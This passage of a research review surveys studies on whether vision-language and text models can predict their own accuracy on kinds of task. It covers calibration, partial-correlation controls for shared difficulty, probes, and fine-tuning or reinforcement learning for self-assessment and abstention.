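A probe fitted before reinforcement learning may stop working afterward. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared probe directions in a text model before and after GRPO and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.44, where 1 would mean no change. Two probes fitted to different samples from the same model can also differ in direction, so this figure does not measure how far the information moved. If an old probe fails after reinforcement learning, the information may still be present in a different direction, and a researcher has to fit a new probe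 to find out.

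## Tests of whether models can predict their own strengths and weaknesses

Someone choosing a VLM might also ask it to predict its accuracy on a whole kind of task, such as reading small print or counting objects, before giving it any work. Most VLMs overestimate their accuracy, as they do for single answers, and they barely distinguish the kinds of task they are better at from those they are worse at. Training can correct the overall level of these estimates, but the level then follows the accuracies in the training data, even when those are another model's.

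### Predicting accuracy on kinds of visual task

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested 27 open VLMs with 2 to 31 billion parameters and six proprietary models. They sorted 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks into 13 kinds of task, such as counting, reading text and visual mathematics. Before a model answered any of these questions, they described one kind of task to it in a sentence, showed it two examples with images, and asked how many of 100 new questions of that kind it would get right. They scored the predictions on the 11 kinds of task that gave a reliable ranking of the models. They excluded one open model that often did not follow the required format, which left 26 open models.

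The 26 open models predicted an average accuracy of 84% but reached 72%, and 23 of them overestimated themselves. The strongest proprietary models underestimated themselves, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18 percentage points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12. A model can also be accurate on average but make large errors about particular tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% and reached 87%, but its lowest prediction was for finding small details in large images, where it got 94% right.

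Kim and Moon then compared the kinds in pairs and checked whether a model predicted lower accuracy on the one it was worse at, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap. The predictions were right in 52% of cases, where chance is 50%. Predictions based on the average accuracy of the other open models were right in 94%, because the same kinds are mostly hard for all VLMs. The models therefore lacked even general knowledge of what is hard for VLMs. When asked directly which of two kinds they would do better on, they were right only 42% of the time, and 67% of their answers named whichever kind came first in the prompt.

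The 52% figure depends somewhat on the examples in the prompt. Four other sets gave 58% to 68%, still far below 94%. Asking about "a typical vision-language model" instead of the model itself raised the figure to 59%, so the models contain a little information about general difficulty that they don't use when predicting their own performance.

The models also mispredicted how image conditions would affect their accuracy. Of the 27 open models, 22 underestimated the effect of object count, predicting nearly the same accuracy for counting 21 to 50 objects as for counting one to three. Most overestimated how much blur would lower their accuracy.

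### Separating shared difficulty from a model's own weaknesses

A model needs no self-knowledge to predict that it will do worse on mathematics than on spatial relations, because that is true of most VLMs. Kim and Moon remove this shared part with a partial correlation. For each kind of task $a$, let $y_a$ be the model's accuracy, $p_a$ its prediction and $R_a$ the average accuracy of the other models. They fit two straight lines:

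$$y_a = \alpha + \beta R_a + e_a, \qquad p_a = \alpha' + \beta' R_a + d_a.$$

The residual $e_a$ is positive where the model does better than expected from the other models' results, and $d_a$ is positive where its prediction is higher than expected from those results. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. The table gives an invented example with two possible sets of predictions.

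| Kind of task | Other models' average | Model's accuracy | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 90% | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Counting | 80% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| Reading text | 70% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| Visual mathematics | 60% | 65% | 65% | 85% |

This model is 5 points better than the others on spatial relations and mathematics, and 5 points worse on counting and reading. Prediction A adds 5 points to the other models' average on every skill. Its ordinary correlation with the model's accuracy is 0.91, but it scores zero because it has no variation left once that average is controlled for. Prediction B doesn't reflect that mathematics is hard for all the models, so its ordinary correlation is only 0.41. But its partial correlation is 1 because it is higher exactly where this model is unusually strong.

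The models' predictions about themselves had an average partial correlation of +0.12 (95% interval −0.03 to +0.28). As a control, Kim and Moon replaced each model's predictions with those that other models had made about themselves, which gave a partial correlation of −0.01. The slight advantage over the control may be due to chance, and it nearly disappeared with the other four sets of examples, where the partial correlation was +0.02 to +0.05.

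The score was low even though there were real differences to predict. Strengths and weaknesses particular to one model accounted for 20% of the variation in accuracy. They were typically 6.5 points in size, compared with the 1.6 points that the limited number of questions would produce by chance.

### What changes once the model starts answering

Kim and Moon next had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it which answers were right, and averaged the probability it gave its own answers. This answer probability had a partial correlation of +0.26 with the model's accuracy (95% interval +0.18 to +0.34), and the correlation was positive in 23 of the 26 models. Using all the questions raised the correlation to +0.36. For other models' answer probabilities on the same questions, it was about zero, so the signal was specific to the model. For the confidence that models stated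 right after answering, it was only +0.13.

There is good evidence that answer probability contains some model-specific information, but weaker evidence that it beats the stated predictions. The two intervals overlap, and answer probability did better in only 17 of the 26 models. The comparison also favours answer probability, because it draws on five attempts at each kind of task, whereas the predictions came before any attempt.

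The signal also has little practical use so far. One possible use is deciding which kinds of task to pass to a stronger system because the model is worst at them. Kim and Moon scored this decision on a scale where 0 means the kinds of task were ranked in random order and 1 means they were ranked correctly. The stated predictions scored 0.02, answer probability on five questions scored 0.11, and the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84. The user mostly needs to know which kinds of task are hard for models in general, and other models' results already show this.

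Linear probes on the hidden states of three VLMs, taken before each model answered, found no model-specific information about kinds of task. Each probe had only about 23 kinds of task to learn from, so it could easily have missed a weak signal.

### Training on a model's own accuracy or another model's

A model could learn what it is bad at from its past results. Kim and Moon first added a record of the model's earlier answers to the prompt. With 15 answers per kind of question, each marked right or wrong, the average error of the models' predictions fell from 22 to 12 points. Repeating the accuracy in the record would have given an error of 9 points. The same answers without marks lowered the error only to 19 points. When the prompt presented another model's record as the model's own, all 26 models shifted their predictions towards the accuracy in that record.

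They then used supervised fine-tuning to train three VLMs to predict their accuracy on 31 narrower kinds of task and 109 image conditions. They tested each model only on categories they had left out of its training. As a control, they trained copies of the models on the accuracies of another model with similar overall accuracy but different strengths. The table gives the results for the kinds of task.

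| Model | Accuracies used in training | Predicted minus actual accuracy | Chose the better of two kinds | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | +15.6 points | 48% | +0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Its own | +2.3 | 53% | −0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-4.6V-Flash's | −7.5 | 61% | −0.31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | None | +12.8 | 57% | +0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Its own | −0.9 | 48% | −0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash's | −9.1 | 63% | −0.11 |
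| GLM-4.6V-Flash | None | +14.8 | 50% | −0.01 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Its own | +0.2 | 68% | +0.36 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Gemma-4-26B-A4B's | +7.6 | 52% | +0.40 |

Training a model on its own accuracy removed nearly all of its overestimation, even on unfamiliar kinds of task. In the control, Qwen and Gemma underestimated themselves after training on the results of the weaker GLM, and GLM overestimated itself after training on a stronger model's results. The improvement therefore came from learning the overall level of accuracy in the training data, which a model could do by predicting the average of those accuracies for every new kind of task.

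The models did not learn which kinds of task are hard for them. After training on their own accuracy, they identified which of two unfamiliar kinds they were more accurate on in 48% to 68% of cases, while choosing by the other models' average accuracy was right in 94% to 96%. GLM's partial correlation rose to +0.36 after this training, but it rose to +0.40 after training on another model's results, so the increase does not show self-knowledge.

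A model trained to predict its own accuracy may get the average right by repeating the number it was trained on, without assessing itself. The same doubt applies to a VLM whose confidence becomes well calibrated after training with a confidence reward. One way to check would be to reward a copy of the VLM for predicting whether another model's answers are right. If the copy's confidence then separated its own right and wrong answers as well as the original VLM's does, the reward would have taught the VLM which questions are hard for both models.

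The study provides limited evidence about reinforcement learning because Kim and Moon used supervised training and did not compare checkpoints from different training stages. Their results therefore don't show which stage made the models overestimate their abilities, or whether reinforcement learning would have taught the models more than supervised fine-tuning did.

### Shared difficulty in text models

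Text models show a similar pattern on single questions. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, allowing only "yes" or "no". On factual questions, a single ranking from easy to hard explained most of the pattern in their replies. The models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said "no".

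The main test uses questions that one model says it can answer and another says it can't, and measures whether the first model does better. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation where 0 means no relationship. The correlation averaged only 0.037 on trivia questions and disappeared among models of equal accuracy. Other models' judgements also predicted a model's success better than its own did. For Claude 3 Haiku on trivia, the average judgement of all the models predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for its own judgement sampled 20 times.

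The apparent exception in mathematics came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. The reasoning models often solved the problem before predicting whether they could, which Moran and Whiting don't count as self-knowledge. Solving the problem first can still give a user a good forecast, but it may take as much computation as answering.

Moran and Whiting suggest that RLVR suppresses self-assessment because hedging and a confident error both earn zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. This is a good reason to expect fewer refusals, but it doesn't explain high stated confidence, which plain RLVR doesn't reward. The comparison also can't test the suggestion because, as in the surveys, the models differ in too many ways.

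A single yes/no reply could miss weak self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes to predict whether a text model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so on the full test sets a model's own hidden states had little or no advantage over another model's.

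On factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's activations did, in all nine comparisons. On mathematics they had no advantage. This test puts the other model's activations at somewhat of a disadvantage, because any information they contain about that model's own success is misleading when the two models disagree. But that could matter only if activations contain model-specific information, so the factual result is still evidence that they do.

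### Predictions before an attempt, and after failures

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked text models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks before writing any code. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, except within the Claude family.

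A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying \$1 for a solved task and charging \$1 for a failed one. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth. Its profits rose, but its AUROC did not improve.

Declining half the contracts at random would have earned nothing, so the profit came from the model's existing ability to rank tasks. For example, a model that accepts 70% of the tasks it can solve and 30% of those it can't earns \$0.20 per contract on average. Experience changed how cautious Sonnet was, much as a record of past answers changed the level of the VLMs' predictions. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate and still earned about nothing.

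The third experiment used multi-step software tasks that were too long for a reasoning model to finish before making its first prediction. The reasoning models were no better than the other models at predicting success, and sometimes worse. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. These results contradict the idea that reasoning training reliably improves self-assessment.

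### What text models learn from self-assessment training

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten text models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The target was the probability that the original model gave the correct option. They then compared the predictions with that accuracy and with *output consistency*, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

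$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. If a model puts 90% on one wrong option out of four and splits the rest evenly, its accuracy on the question is about 3%, but its consistency is 0.69.

On medical topics left out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely than accuracy on medical questions. Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learn their success rates on familiar questions and fall back on consistency elsewhere. If so, the models can't detect errors they make every time on unfamiliar questions.

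Training may have failed to teach the VLMs their weaknesses because Kim and Moon asked about a kind of task. A model can use the consistency of its answers when a prompt contains one specific question, but it has no single set of answer probabilities for a kind of task. Nobody has tested this explanation.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six text models to choose between solving a question and passing it to a stronger system. Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, gave a reward of +1 if the choice matched whether the original model could solve the question, and −1 otherwise. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, reinforcement learning reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 (the average of the F1 scores for the two choices), compared with 0.41 to 0.65 for three forms of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model also lost most of its ability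 to solve problems after SFT on bare labels, but kept it after reinforcement learning.

To separate self-knowledge from general difficulty, Yang and colleagues tested two Qwen3 text models, trained only on mathematics or science, on 722 programming problems. The models' choices about whether to solve a problem had a partial correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success rates, after controlling for the success rate of another text model, OLMoE-1B-7B. When the researchers instead controlled for the models' own success rates, the correlation with OLMoE's success rate was only 0.04 to 0.09. Before training, the models chose to solve every problem, so the correlation with their own success rates came from the training.

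However, a single small model is a weak control. If OLMoE fails on most of the problems, its success rate will be similar for moderately hard and very hard ones, so the result still partly reflects difficulty that the models share. Kim and Moon use a stricter control, averaging over many models. The trained models also wrote a rationale before choosing and might have started to solve the problem in it, although a version that chose first did about as well.

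This experiment rewarded correct self-assessment, so the result does not show that plain RLVR teaches self-assessment. It does suggest that the failure of supervised training in VLMs may not extend to reinforcement learning. Comparing a VLM trained with this reward to a copy trained with labels from another model would test that.

### Training VLMs to decline unknown questions

A model can also act on its limits by declining to answer. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, trained LLaVA-1.5 to say "I don't know" when asked about a clear image of something it could not identify or lacked facts about. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted the question as known if at least seven were right. They then trained the model to favour the correct answer on known questions and a refusal on unknown ones.

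The *truthful rate* is the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or, if they were unknown, declined. Unknown questions made up 40% of the test. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, prompted with two examples and an invitation to refuse. CPO and ORPO are preference methods related to DPO.

| Training | Answered correctly | Unknown and declined | Truthful rate |
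|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 12.4% | 57.9% |
| SFT | 27.6% | 36.8% | 64.4% |
| CPO | 42.8% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| ORPO | 40.0% | 26.5% | 66.5% |

The gain requires some ability to tell known questions from unknown ones. If the untrained model had declined another tenth of its questions at random, it would have gained 2.8 points from proper refusals and lost 4.6 points of correct answers. CPO gained 12.1 points and lost only 2.7. SFT taught the model to decline much more often, but the model lost 17.9 points of correct answers. Some of the ability carried over to ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, where ORPO raised the truthful rate from 56.1% to 63.8%.

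Song and colleagues also tested whether the model recognises its knowledge boundary or has only learned a stock phrase. They forced it to write "I don't know" and measured the average log-probability of those words. Before ORPO training, it was −0.88 on known questions and −0.80 on unknown ones. Afterwards, it was −0.76 and −0.63. They take the gap between known and unknown questions after training as proof that the model has internalised the boundary.

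The figures support a weaker conclusion. Of the 0.13 gap, 0.08 existed before training, and training made refusal more likely on both kinds of question. A gap between averages also doesn't show that the model separates the two kinds well. The model may have learned to decline questions about obscure subjects, which most VLMs would get wrong. Training a copy of the model on questions sorted by what another VLM knows would show how much of the improvement depends on what this model knows.
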